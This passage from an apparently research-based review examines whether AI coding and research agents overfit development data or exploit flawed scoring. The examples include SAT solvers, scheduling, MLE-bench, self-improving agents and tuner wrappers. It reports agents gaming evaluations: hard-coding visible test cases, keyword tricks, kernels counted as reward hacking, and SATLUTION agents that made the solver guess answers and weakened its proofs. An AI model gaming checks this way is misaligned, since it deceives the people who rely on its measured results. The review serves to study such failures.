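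These wins show that agent-written solvers can do well on instances their developers could not choose, but not that any of them beat satsuma-iter+kissat overall.

### One solver per family

Green and colleagues also tested how fast a solver can be if it only has to work on one family of formulas. For each of the 189 families, they gave a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, 80% of the instances and told it to write a specialised solver from scratch. The agent had two hours of working time and could submit up to ten versions for testing. The test server ran each version on the other 20% as well, but never showed the agent those results.

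Many of the resulting solvers work differently from ordinary SAT solvers. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves they have no solution by counting rooks and rows, which is far quicker than searching for one.

As the baseline for each family, Green and colleagues used whichever of the overall winners of the last four SAT Competitions did best on the development instances. The specialised solvers beat this baseline on the held-out instances of 121 families (64%). On average (geometric mean), they cut the PAR-2 score to a twelfth of the baseline's, or to a fifth when the time for checking the answers is included. For one family, the agent had found a quick way to write proofs that took very long to check. Including the checking time turned a 917-fold advantage into a score more than three times worse than the baseline's.

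The solvers showed little sign of overfitting within families. A typical version's held-out score was 1% worse than its development score. About 6% of versions did at least ten times worse on held-out instances, but almost 5% did at least ten times better. Overfitting would make held-out scores worse, not better, so most of these differences probably come from small test sets and varied families.

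The worst failure shows how much a single instance can matter in a small family. One graph-colouring family had ten ordinary formulas and one *shuffled* formula, with renamed variables and reordered clauses. The shuffled formula was assigned to the held-out set by chance, and the agent had never seen anything like it. The specialised solver's score was 10,000 times worse than the baseline's with that formula included, but 14 times better with it excluded.

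Green and colleagues divided each family at random, so development and held-out instances usually came from the same source. Parameter tuning also works best under this condition. Ordinary tuning for software verification made SPEAR 500 times faster on new instances from that family, so part of the specialised solvers' advantage may come from specialisation in general. Measuring how much the agents add would require comparing their solvers with competition winners tuned separately for each family.

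Most of these solvers check whether a formula has the expected structure and return "unknown" if it does not, so they rarely attempt other families. Only 27 of the 189 attempted more than half of them. Returning "unknown" is a safer response to distribution shift than that of a tuned general-purpose solver, which may become slower without warning.

Green and colleagues then put specialised solvers into five real systems, including tools for checking circuits and programs and one for installing software packages. On new tasks, the solvers beat the systems' usual methods in only two. These methods were harder to beat than the competition winners, and some of them skip the proofs, reuse work from one formula to the next, or avoid SAT altogether.

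### Flow shops and travelling salesmen

In *optimisation problems*, a program looks for the best solution it can find within a time limit, so scores measure solution quality instead of running time. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on five such problems. The agents worked in isolated accounts with access to only the development instances. After an agent finished, the researchers froze its chosen solver and used a separate program to run it on held-out instances.

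Two of the problems are classics. In *flow-shop scheduling*, every job passes through the same machines in the same order, and the solver arranges the jobs so that the last one finishes as early as possible. In the *travelling salesman problem*, the solver looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For each problem, the agents received an existing solver to improve. The flow-shop solver repeatedly removes some jobs from the schedule and puts them back in better places. The travelling-salesman solver, EAX, keeps a population of round trips and combines pairs of them into new ones.

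The table shows the average gap, the percentage by which a solution exceeds the best known value, so lower is better. OpenEvolve and ReEvo are programs that use a language model within a fixed search procedure. In the flow-shop solver, ReEvo could change only the one part that the researchers had chosen.

| Solver | Flow shop, development | Flow shop, held-out | Salesman, development | Salesman, held-out |
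|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.00 | 2.05 | 0.3708 | 2.2405 |
| Original, population 100 instead of 300 | – | – | 0.0217 | 0.0143 |
| Agent with GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 0.53 | 0.0035 | 0.0734 |
| Agent with Kimi K3 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.0060 | 0.0144 |
| Agent with GLM-5.3 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.0084 | 0.0511 |
| Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.0048 | 0.0203 |
| OpenEvolve with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.37 | 0.91 | 0.0093 | 0.0412 |
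| ReEvo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.81 | 1.94 | – | – |

On flow-shop scheduling, the gains carried over fully to unseen instances. The agents' solvers had gaps 45 to 67% smaller than the original solver's on the development instances, which had 100 or 200 jobs, and 48 to 78% smaller on held-out instances with 300 to 800 jobs. The agents' ranking stayed the same, except that GPT-6 Astra's solver moved from third to second place.

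On the travelling salesman problem, GPT-6 Astra produced the best solver on the development instances but the worst of the four agents' solvers on the held-out ones. For a tour of 1,000 kilometres, its solver's average excess over the best known tour was 35 metres on the development instances and 734 metres on the held-out ones. The original solver, with its population reduced from 300 to 100, averaged 217 metres on the development instances and 143 metres on the held-out ones. All four agents' solvers beat this modified version on the development instances, but none did on the held-out ones, although Kimi K3's almost matched it.

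### Overfitting or larger instances?

Overfitting would explain this reversal, but the instance sizes and time limits also changed. The held-out instances had 21,215 to 47,608 cities, while the largest development instance had 19,402. The solvers had an hour for each held-out instance, compared with 15 or 20 minutes during development.

Several details suggest that the change in instance size contributed to the larger gaps. The original solver's gap grew sixfold on the held-out instances even though no agent had modified it, so the larger instances must have been much harder for at least some designs. Two instances, with 43,748 and 47,608 cities, contributed 79% of GPT-6 Astra's total gap. On the other 19, its average gap was about 0.017%. That is still almost five times its development gap, but even the smallest of those 19 instances was larger than any the agent had worked with.

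The agents' changes fit this explanation. The agents did not change the method for combining tours and mostly adjusted the population, the starting tours, the timing of the search phases and the amount of local improvement. Timing that works well for 10,000 cities and 15 minutes may work badly for 47,000 cities and an hour.

Lucky random seeds are a less likely cause, because every development score averaged ten runs on each of 33 instances. But the agents may have fitted their solvers to those 33 instances. A test would be to run the frozen solvers on new instances, with the same size and time limits as in development. If GPT-6 Astra's gap stayed near 0.0035%, the whole loss would be due to distribution shift. If it rose to 0.02%, the agent's apparent lead over the simple parameter change would have come from overfitting. The experiment had no such set of instances, so it cannot distinguish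 overfitting from distribution shift.

It also cannot show that GPT-6 Astra is worse at this task than the other models. The ten runs per instance measure only how much a finished solver's results vary, so they do not show how different the solver would have been if the agent had started over.

### What a stronger baseline changes

The agents reduced the original EAX solver's gap on held-out instances by 97 to 99%, but changing a single parameter did slightly better than the best of their solvers. Lv and colleagues conclude that the agents' changes to EAX show no benefit beyond what a simple adjustment achieves. This is an example of the weak-baseline problem, because the gain over the original solver carried over to new instances but did not require a better algorithm.

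The original population of 300 was better for finding the best known tour, which EAX did in seven of 210 held-out runs, compared with one for a population of 100. A large population may work very well when it has enough time, but an hour was probably too short on the largest maps. A fair baseline therefore needs tuning for the map sizes and time limit of the test.

Lv and colleagues also asked three of the agents to write solvers from scratch, without the EAX code. All three solvers beat the original EAX on the held-out instances, with gaps of 0.40%, 0.73% and 2.20% compared with 2.24%, but their gaps were 28 to 153 times as large as that of EAX with a population of 100. Someone who used only the original EAX as a baseline could have concluded that agents had outdone an expert solver from scratch.

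On flow-shop scheduling, by contrast, the agents did better writing a solver from scratch than improving the existing one. Their schedules on held-out instances were on average 0.22 to 0.46% shorter than the best values in the benchmark's reference list, and each solver beat the listed value in at least 1,300 of its 1,800 runs. Some runs exceeded their time limits, but by no more than six seconds on limits of at least six minutes, so the improvements on the listed values are real. The gains also suggest that the supplied solver was a weak starting point, and Lv and colleagues caution that they did not compare the results with every available flow-shop solver. The development ranking was misleading here too, since Kimi K3's from-scratch solver was the best of the three on the development instances and the worst on the held-out ones.

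The choice of baseline matters just as much in SAT solving. *AutoSAT* (Sun et al., 2026) let language models rewrite at most nine heuristics in a simplified SAT solver, while SATLUTION's agents could edit almost everything. AutoSAT beat both the older solver MiniSat and versions of MiniSat with tuned parameters on 12 of 19 test datasets, but it beat Kissat and its tuned versions on only four.

Including tuned versions makes this a much better comparison than using default settings alone. It shows that the rewritten heuristics often achieved what tuning MiniSat's parameters could not. But on the other 15 datasets, someone with access to Kissat and a parameter tuner would have done at least as well without AutoSAT. AutoModSAT, a later system for more complex solvers, divides the solver's code into modules and then uses an evolutionary method to search for better heuristics.

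### Industrial problems and reliability

The remaining three problems in Lv and colleagues' study come from a contest series in which companies supply real planning tasks. The first is to cut glass sheets with as little waste as possible while avoiding defects. The second is to schedule maintenance on an electricity grid to keep risk low. The third is to load car parts into trucks, subject to stacking rules, delivery times and axle weight limits.

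The agents started from strong solvers: one derived from the contest winner for glass cutting, an existing search program for maintenance, and the sixth-placed entry for truck loading. Each table cell gives the development result first and the held-out result second. A run is valid if it returned a solution that obeys all the rules of the problem.

| Solver | Glass wasted (%) | Maintenance, valid runs (%) | Trucks, gap to best contest result (%) | Trucks, valid runs (%) |
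|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.96 → 5.34 | 87 → 53 | 1.04 → 0.42 | 97 → 86 |
| Agent with Kimi K3 | 5.92 → 5.19 | 98 → 60 | 0.08 → −0.29 | 99 → 95 |
| Agent with GLM-5.3 | 5.86 → 5.32 | 100 → 84 | 0.91 → 0.27 | 100 → 87 |
| Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.92 → 5.30 | 100 → 76 | 0.83 → 0.21 | 98 → 86 |

The development and held-out sets contain different instances, so solvers are best compared within each set. For glass cutting, all three agents improved on the original solver in both sets. Kimi K3's advantage grew from 0.04 percentage points on the development set to 0.16 on the held-out set, where its solver wasted less glass than the original on 13 of the 15 instances and the same amount on the other two. GLM-5.3 had the largest advantage of the three on the development set but the smallest on the held-out set.

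GLM-5.3's glass-cutting solver also exceeded the memory limit in 15 of its 45 held-out runs. All 45 cutting plans passed the official checker, which tests only the plan, and the waste figures show a small improvement. But a machine that enforced the memory limit could have stopped those 15 runs, so Lv and colleagues do not accept the solver as an improvement under the common rules.

In maintenance scheduling, the solvers from GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek returned valid schedules in all 45 development runs but failed in 7 and 11 of the 45 held-out runs, respectively. The original solver also did much worse on the held-out instances, so they were probably harder. All three agents' solvers remained more reliable than the original. But the development set had only 15 instances, each run three times, so a solver that handles all of them may still fail on a kind of constraint that none of them contains.

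The failures also make it harder to compare the quality of the schedules. All the solvers in the comparison returned valid schedules every time on only six of the 15 held-out instances. On those six, which are likely to be the easier ones, the agents' versions reduced the risk score by 1.1 to 1.2%. Some of this small gain may come from the hardware, because the agents' solvers ran with four parallel threads on one type of processor, while the original ran with one thread on another.

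The truck-loading result is more convincing. Kimi K3's solver beat the original on cost and reliability. On the 83 held-out instances where a full comparison was possible, its average cost was also 0.29% below the lowest cost reached by any contest entry. A weak starting solver cannot explain this second gap, because it is measured against the best contest results. However, the contest entries ran years earlier and probably on other machines.

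When the agents wrote truck-loading solvers from scratch, all three solvers returned valid plans in every one of the 315 held-out runs, while the original contest solver did so in 271. But the agent-written solvers' plans cost 22 to 64% more than the best contest results.

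## Do machine-learning research agents overfit the data that guides them?

Machine-learning research agents overfit little when they see only scores from a large, fixed development set, but they overfit badly when the set has only a handful of cases or when they can read the cases and build the answers into their work. These agents write and revise code that trains a model, much as SATLUTION's agents revise SAT solvers. Papers on the subject usually call the development set the *validation set*.

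### The cost of choosing by validation score

Many of the experiments use MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent gets a contest's training data, works for about a day and submits one solution. It earns a medal if the solution would have ranked high enough among the human entries. The agent may produce many candidates, but it has to choose one without knowing their test scores.

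Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that choosing an agent's final submission by its test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026).

The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better validation could achieve, because part of that gap is a winner's curse: picking the candidate with the best test score also selects for luck on the test set. Toledo and colleagues also found that results got worse when agents ran for longer, which they attributed to overfitting.

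### Hidden, fixed evaluation in AIRA2

Performance could decline over long runs because the agents gradually adapt their models to the particular validation examples. Or the scores might be so unreliable that a longer search finds more candidates with falsely high scores. In many earlier systems, each candidate program split the data in its own way, evaluated itself and reported the result, so a lucky split could make a poor candidate look good. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also saw bugs in evaluation code produce perfect scores, after which the search made no further progress.

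Their agent at Meta, AIRA2, takes the measurement out of the candidates' hands:

1. Before the search starts, the researchers divide the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. The agents never see the correct answers for the second and third parts.
3. A separate program runs each candidate and tells the agents only its score on the second part.
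4. When time runs out, the system picks the candidate with the best score on the third part.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the agent with and without this protocol on 30 of the contests, with three runs planned for each. The table shows the agent's average percentile rank among contest entries, where first place is 100 and last place is 0.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
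| With hidden, fixed evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| With self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

These numbers come from the paper's results table and give differences of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, but the paper's text reports 13.0 and 18.4. The standard errors are around four points, so the protocol clearly helped whichever figures are correct. Without it, two more days of searching did not improve performance. The fall of half a point between 24 and 72 hours is well within the noise, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an early peak followed by a decline.

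To check whether the agents had adapted to the validation examples, the researchers compared making the final choice with the data that had guided the search and making it with the untouched third part. The two methods differed very little, and test results kept improving as the search went on. If the agents had been fitting the search data, choosing by it should have given steadily worse test results. Choosing by test score would have added about four points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

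Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not memorisation, caused the earlier decline. This noise still produces overfitting in the sense used here, because the search keeps whatever scores well by luck. But it is much easier to fix than memorisation, because a hard or easy split no longer affects the ranking once all candidates are evaluated on the same examples.

The comparison switched the whole protocol on or off, so it cannot separate the effects of fixed splits, hidden answers and outside scoring. The third part of the data probably contributed least, since choosing by it made so little difference. At 24 hours, 57.8% of runs with the protocol earned at least a bronze medal, compared with 46.5% without it, but the shares with gold were almost the same, at 32.2% and 30.7%. The protocol seems to have improved bad runs more than the best ones, which would make sense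 if the main danger was that an occasional false score would ruin a search.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't rule out that real overfitting could appear with more computing power. They also warn that the language model may have seen winning Kaggle solutions in training, since many are public. A longer search may then have more chances to recall one, and hidden validation data would not reveal this.

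### Can a short description reproduce the gain?

Bertran and colleagues, who gave agents one bit of feedback per query, also tested for memorisation more directly. A gain that depends on quirks of thousands of validation examples should be impossible to describe in a few words, while a good general method should survive a short description. They used Claude Opus in three roles:

1. An *explorer* improves a model for up to several hundred rounds, guided by its validation score.
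2. A *compressor* reads the explorer's records and describes the method in at most 64 or 32 tokens. (A token is a short word or part of one.)
3. A *reproducer*, with no memory of the search, gets only the description and the training data. It trains a model without seeing any validation scores.

One description for an image-recognition task specifies a standard type of network, its layer sizes and a few training settings, and rules out two common refinements. It doesn't refer to any particular images.

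The eight datasets ranged from census records and film reviews to image generation and language modelling. The explorers set a new best score 41 times, and the researchers compressed a description of the method behind each. Given a 32-token description, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it in 38 of the 41 cases. The three misses were all in image recognition. A language-modelling method survived compression to 16 tokens but failed at eight, which left no room for essential settings. Reproducers given no description did about as well as the explorers' first attempts.

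The 5% margin makes some of these successes less impressive. On film reviews, a reproducer with an empty description reached 91.1% accuracy, while the final model in a separate run with one-bit feedback reached 94.3%. A reproducer could fail to recover any of the improvement and still pass. The gene-expression task was a harder test, with corresponding figures of 61.8% and 74.9%, and the reproducers passed at all four checkpoints. But the margin is too wide in every task to detect a score inflated by a point or two through chance. The held-out data provide better evidence on small errors. Bertran and colleagues found gaps of at most 1.9 percentage points in the five classification tasks with one-bit feedback.

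They then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers that their only objective was to maximise the validation score, and let them read the validation examples with the answers. For five datasets they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and in two of these they used data with deliberate errors in the labels. This time the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The explorers had trained on the validation examples.

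Reproducers given descriptions of up to 128 tokens could not match these inflated scores. The test, which flags a checkpoint when its result can't be reproduced, caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints but also flagged six of the other 64. It therefore works well when overfitting is large and blatant.

The 38 cases are weak evidence of how often overfitting happens in ordinary work, because Bertran and colleagues designed the conditions to provoke it. They also changed several things at once. The agents needed access to the examples to train on them, but the experiment does not show whether agents with access and a neutral instruction would have done the same.

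### The record of human researchers

Studies of human researchers also found little harm from heavy reuse of large test sets. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that the field had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. According to Bertran and colleagues, accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones.

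In Schneider and colleagues' terms for tuning, there was a generalization gap but little sign of overtuning. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost much of their lead. A small distribution shift is a more likely explanation, because even a careful copy of a selection procedure may yield slightly harder images. The 2019 study of Kaggle contests by Roelofs and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

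These results make the findings with scores-only agents less surprising. But the test sets in the image study had 10,000 and 50,000 images, and people generally used them to compare whole methods. Neither study shows what happens when an agent revises its work hundreds of times against 20 examples.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

When the product is a trained model, the held-out data usually consists of more examples of the same task. An improved agent or training method should also work on other tasks, which is a harder requirement.

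Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites the code of a research agent. The language model inside the agent stays the same. The search works as follows:

1. An outer agent proposes a change to the code of the best research agent so far.
2. The changed agent works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design, with a fixed budget for each. It sees only public scores.
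3. The system scores its solutions on private data and averages the results into a grade.
4. If the grade beats the previous best, the changed agent becomes the new starting point.

Over eight days, the system tried 99 changes and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The system used the grade to choose among agents, so the grade is a development score, and some of the increase is probably luck.

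Srikanth and colleagues ran the original agent and two of the improved ones on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. One was *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a set of 18 research tasks in which agents see only validation scores and a separate program tests the final choice once. The others covered Kaggle contests, programming contests and weather forecasting. Both improved agents beat the original on all four, and the final one at least matched the agent built by Weco's staff.

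However, the gains did not grow steadily. The agent from step 47 did better on Kaggle contests and weather forecasting than the final agent from step 85, which had the higher grade. This may be overtuning with respect to those two benchmarks, or just noise, since each task had only three runs. Srikanth and colleagues consider some reversals normal when the grade averages very different kinds of task.

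Two changes to the code help explain why so much of the improvement carried over, because neither is specific to the tasks used to grade the agent. The original agent put its entire search history into every prompt. The final version used a short summary, which made its prompts about seven times smaller on Kaggle contests and up to about 50 times smaller elsewhere, so it could make more attempts on the same budget. It also developed several lines of work instead of always refining the leading solution.

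Other changes did little or had an ambiguous effect. One rule was meant to stop the agent from picking a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it. Another change fixed a scoring script that had failed every test case in a task whenever one case failed. That fix may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research, though it would not explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

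The outside tests used only agents from this one run, not those from two other runs, which accepted two and four changes. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one false acceptance can send the rest of a run in the wrong direction, because every later change builds on it.

### Fast kernels that do not speed up training

Srikanth and colleagues also measured a gap that a private copy of the same score could not reveal. The agents had sped up kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor, when each kernel was timed by itself. The researchers then used the kernels in training three kinds of neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained.

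The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The original agent's kernels failed in 55% of them, compared with 39% for both the agent from step 47 and the agent built by Weco's staff, and 32% for the final agent. Srikanth and colleagues call these failures reward hacking, meaning a better measured score without a matching improvement in the real goal. A kernel that really is fast in isolation may still not help a larger program in which other operations take most of the time.

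The failure rate fell from 55% to 32%, or from about 21 to 12 of the 38 combinations. If the combinations were independent, a difference that large would be fairly unlikely by chance, but some of them share a kernel or a training program. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a private test will decide the score, which could have reduced the failures, but the experiment did not test the reminder separately.

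### Agent optimisers on new terminal tasks

Improving an agent on one set of tasks can also make it worse on another. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, compared three programs that improve AI agents, including one made by RELAI, where they work. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent types commands to do things such as configure a web server or recover a password.

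Each optimiser could run the agent 200 times on 12 hard tasks. GEPA, which Hu and Tang restarted from its own best result, changed only the agent's written instructions. Meta Harness changed the code around the language model. RELAI's program could change both, and rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues then tested the agents on the same 12 tasks and ten new ones, with two attempts at each.

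Their transfer score covers all 22 tasks and so includes the 12 that guided the search. Subtracting those gives the results on the new tasks alone:

| Agent | Successes on the 12 development tasks (of 24 attempts) | Successes on the ten new tasks (of 20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI | 19 | 13 |

GEPA's agent improved on the development tasks but did worse than the original on the new ones. RELAI's agent had the best score across all 22 tasks, but Meta Harness's agent had one more success on the new tasks. With only 20 attempts, two equally good agents could easily differ by three or four successes, so the table does not establish a ranking.

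The contents of the agents are better evidence than these scores. GEPA had expanded the instructions from five lines to 103, and much of the added text was lessons about individual tasks. Meta Harness made more general changes that are useful for almost any terminal task. They helped the agent recognise when a command had finished and recover from badly formed tool requests.

Wang and colleagues argue that RELAI's rule against breaking earlier successes filters out narrow tricks. This is plausible, because a trick that helps with one task often hurts performance on another. But the three optimisers also differed in many other ways, and Meta Harness did just as well on the new tasks without the rule.

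### Training methods for safer models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported more consistent transfer. In this project, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

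Three to five benchmarks guided the work on each behaviour. If a model's score on benchmark b rises from its baseline to a new value, and 1 is a perfect score, the share of the possible improvement is

$$\text{closed}_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so a trick that works on only some benchmarks scores zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

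For all ten behaviours, the method with the best development score also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark instead, the result did not generalise.

They also tested the methods in Petri, an automated audit that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour. For this test they chose, from the leading methods, the one with the best result on the hidden benchmark. They point out that this choice turned the hidden benchmark into development data, leaving only the audit as a clean test. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

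The comparison with the untrained model shows that the methods help, but not that the full gain seen in development carried over. The winning score for each behaviour was also the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection inflates the score, including in their comparison with ideas from 28 human researchers, who could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Anthropic adds that audits like Petri only approximate real-world behaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

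### Agents built to order

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. They gave coding agents 25 assignments: ten to build a new AI agent from a written specification, ten to add features to an existing one, and five to raise an agent's score on a benchmark. Five language models attempted each assignment. The models could test their work on a few development cases and get feedback, and the researchers then tested the finished product on hidden cases.

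In the first two groups, each assignment had only two development cases and six hidden ones. Eleven of the 50 newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the development cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One had the two development cases written into its code. Many of the newly built agents also crashed or ran out of time on the hidden cases, and 58% of the runs the researchers traced produced no valid result.

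Part of this gap comes from incomplete work. The hidden cases deliberately tested requirements that the specification stated but the two examples did not cover. A builder that implemented only what the examples needed would do well on them and badly on the hidden cases, even if it never tuned anything to a score. Its results on the two examples would look the same as those of a builder that implemented the whole specification.

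The five benchmark assignments are a cleaner test of overfitting because their development and hidden cases came from the same pool. The selected agents gained an average of 13.1 points on development cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. Based on the benchmark's totals, these assignments had an average of 22 development cases each. If every case were pass or fail and the agent passed half of them, the score would have a standard error of about 11 points. Choosing the best of just four equally good versions would then overstate the winner's performance by about 11 points, or somewhat less if the versions tended to pass the same cases. Selection noise alone could therefore explain most of the difference between the development and hidden gains.

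But Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence in 14 of the 25 benchmark runs, where they judged that builders had fitted their agents to the visible cases. In one assignment, two builders made their agents look for keywords and follow ready-made instructions for the kinds of task they had seen. One of these agents gained 59.4 points on the development cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. Luck is very unlikely to produce a gain that large, even with only about 20 cases.

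In a follow-up on two of the building assignments, adding development cases did not reliably raise the hidden score. Going from none to two raised it by about 30 points, but going from two to four made no difference in one assignment and seemed to lower the score in the other. However, each condition had only three attempts, and in other repeats the same model scored 33, 33 and 91 on one assignment. The experiment also stopped at four cases, far fewer than in the studies where gains held up.

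### Why the results differ

The studies differ in at least three important ways: how much data each score was based on, what the agent could see, and how widely its methods had to work.

| Experiment | Data behind the development score | What guided the agents | Gain on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, normal conditions | Mostly 5,000 to 50,000 examples | Scores | Largely held |
| Compression, provoked overfitting | Often far fewer examples | Examples with answers | Often disappeared |
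| AIDE² | Three families of tasks | Scores and records of earlier runs | Positive on four benchmarks |
| Safety training | Three to five benchmarks | Scores | Positive for all ten behaviours |
| GEPA on Terminal-Bench | 12 tasks | Records of attempts | Possibly negative |
| AgentSWE, benchmark assignments | About 22 cases | Cases and feedback | Mostly disappeared |

An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.7 points with 5,000 examples and 11 points with 22. A real two-point improvement is therefore easy to see with 5,000 examples but can't be distinguished from noise with 22. Hu and Tang's controlled comparison of 16 and 256 questions also supports the amount of data as an explanation.

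An agent that can read the individual cases can write a rule for each one, if what it produces has room for those rules. An agent that sees only scores has to find something that works on the whole set. A 103-line set of instructions or a program that looks for keywords has plenty of room for such rules, but a 32-token description of a training method has almost none. Access to the cases does not always lead to overfitting. Meta Harness had full records of earlier attempts and used them to fix general faults.

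**Breadth of the development tasks.** A trick for Kaggle contests would not have raised AIDE²'s grade much if it harmed the agent's work on algorithms. The geometric mean imposed a similar requirement in the safety experiments. When only one benchmark guided the search in an otherwise identical experiment, the gains failed to generalise.

The studies also use different standards of success. AIDE² and the study of safety training methods mainly tested whether the result beat the starting point on other benchmarks, while AgentSWE measured how much of the development gain remained. AgentSWE's benchmark assignments were a modest success by the first standard, because the average hidden score rose by 1.8 points and 13 of the 25 agents beat their starting versions, but about 86% of the development gain was lost. The results would be easier to compare if AIDE² and the safety study also reported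 the share of the development gain that remained on new tasks.

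## When does an optimiser exploit the scoring instead of solving the problem?

An optimiser exploits the scoring when a flaw in the measurement gives a candidate a better score than it deserves, the search reaches that candidate, and nothing rejects it. This requires no intention, because the search simply keeps whatever scores best. If the scoring program records a crash as a very short run, the search keeps the candidate that crashes. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes early cases from machine learning, such as a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. Parameter tuners exploited scoring flaws in similar ways when tuning solvers, long before AI agents could edit code.

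### Tuners that prefer broken settings

A tuner usually runs a solver through a small program called a *wrapper*. The wrapper starts the solver with the chosen settings, is supposed to stop it at the time limit, and reports a cost. In practice, the cost c(θ, π) in the definition of algorithm configuration is whatever number the wrapper returns.

Eggensperger and colleagues list what went wrong in thousands of their own tuning experiments. Solvers, including commercial ones, crashed, gave wrong answers, ignored their time or memory limits, and reported false running times, some of them negative. Developers test the default settings thoroughly, but they can't test every combination. The SAT solver Riss, for example, has 214 parameters and about 10⁸⁶ combinations of settings. A tuner tries many unusual combinations and keeps those that finish early.

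Suppose one setting of the invented solver Finch solves an instance in 40 seconds, and another crashes after a tenth of a second. If the wrapper measures only how long the program ran, the crash looks 400 times as fast, and no working setting can beat it. Wrong answers have a similar advantage, because on hard problems the bug that causes them often cuts the search short, which also reduces the running time.

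This happened with Glucose in 2012, when a tuner found record-breaking settings that had activated a bug. Eggensperger and colleagues later reconstructed the case with 12 runs of SMAC that treated every answer from Glucose as correct. They then scored the chosen settings twice, once treating every answer as correct and once giving the worst possible result, a PAR-10 of 3,000 seconds, to any setting with at least one wrong answer. Between 300 and 3,000 seconds into the tuning, SMAC found settings that improved the first score and pushed the second towards 3,000. Both scores came from held-out instances, so a held-out test that didn't check the answers would have confirmed the false record.

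Measurement faults can also make a tuner reject good settings. Some solvers round their time limit down to whole seconds. If the best setting so far takes 0.8 seconds, a tuner may give other settings the same limit. The solver then rounds the limit to zero, and all of those settings fail.

In one published comparison of the tuners SMAC and GGA++, the wrapper for SMAC was meant to stop slow runs but stopped only the process that had launched them. The solvers kept running, sometimes for days, and slowed the machine. A typo in the same wrapper also counted every solved unsatisfiable instance as a timeout. GGA++ did not use this wrapper, so SMAC was an unfairly weak baseline. When Eggensperger and colleagues ran SMAC with a similarly broken wrapper on five machines, only one machine finished within the two-day limit. A day later, three of the others were still frozen and the researchers could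 not reach the fourth.

Some faults are much harder to notice. Hundreds of tuning runs writing to one shared disk slowed individual solver runs by a factor of 100. One solver's running time changed by up to 20% when it was given the full path to the instance file instead of a short one, because the length of the path affected where the data sat in memory.

### A wrapper that does not trust the solver

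Eggensperger and colleagues propose using the same carefully tested wrapper for every solver and tuner in a comparison. The wrapper measures running time itself and enforces time and memory limits from outside the solver, using runsolver, which SAT competitions have used for years. For SAT, the wrapper also checks the answers. Crashes and wrong answers should receive a heavy penalty, so that the tuner doesn't favour settings that cause them.

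They also recommend searching the parameter space for bugs and fixing or excluding the faulty parts before tuning. Temporary files should go on a local disk, and processor time is usually a better measure than elapsed time. A tuner should never control a parameter that changes the problem itself, such as the permitted memory or how close to the optimum a solution must be to count as solved. Warning signs during a run include many crashes and an elapsed time far above the processor time reported to the tuner.

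The wrapper's user has to write an answer check for each new type of problem. Runsolver can also lose track of a process that detaches itself or starts work on another machine. A parameter setting can trigger this behaviour only if the developer's code already allows it, but an agent that edits code could add it.

### SATLUTION without its rules

SATLUTION's agents produced a solver that beat the 2025 competition winner in their developers' test. They could edit almost the whole solver, including the parts that make its answers trustworthy. In an early trial of 20 cycles, when the agents had no written rules to follow, Yu and colleagues counted seven failures and eight cycles that made the solver significantly worse. Some of the agents' changes made the solver stop early and guess "satisfiable". Others weakened the proofs it had to produce, or gave speedups that nobody could reproduce.

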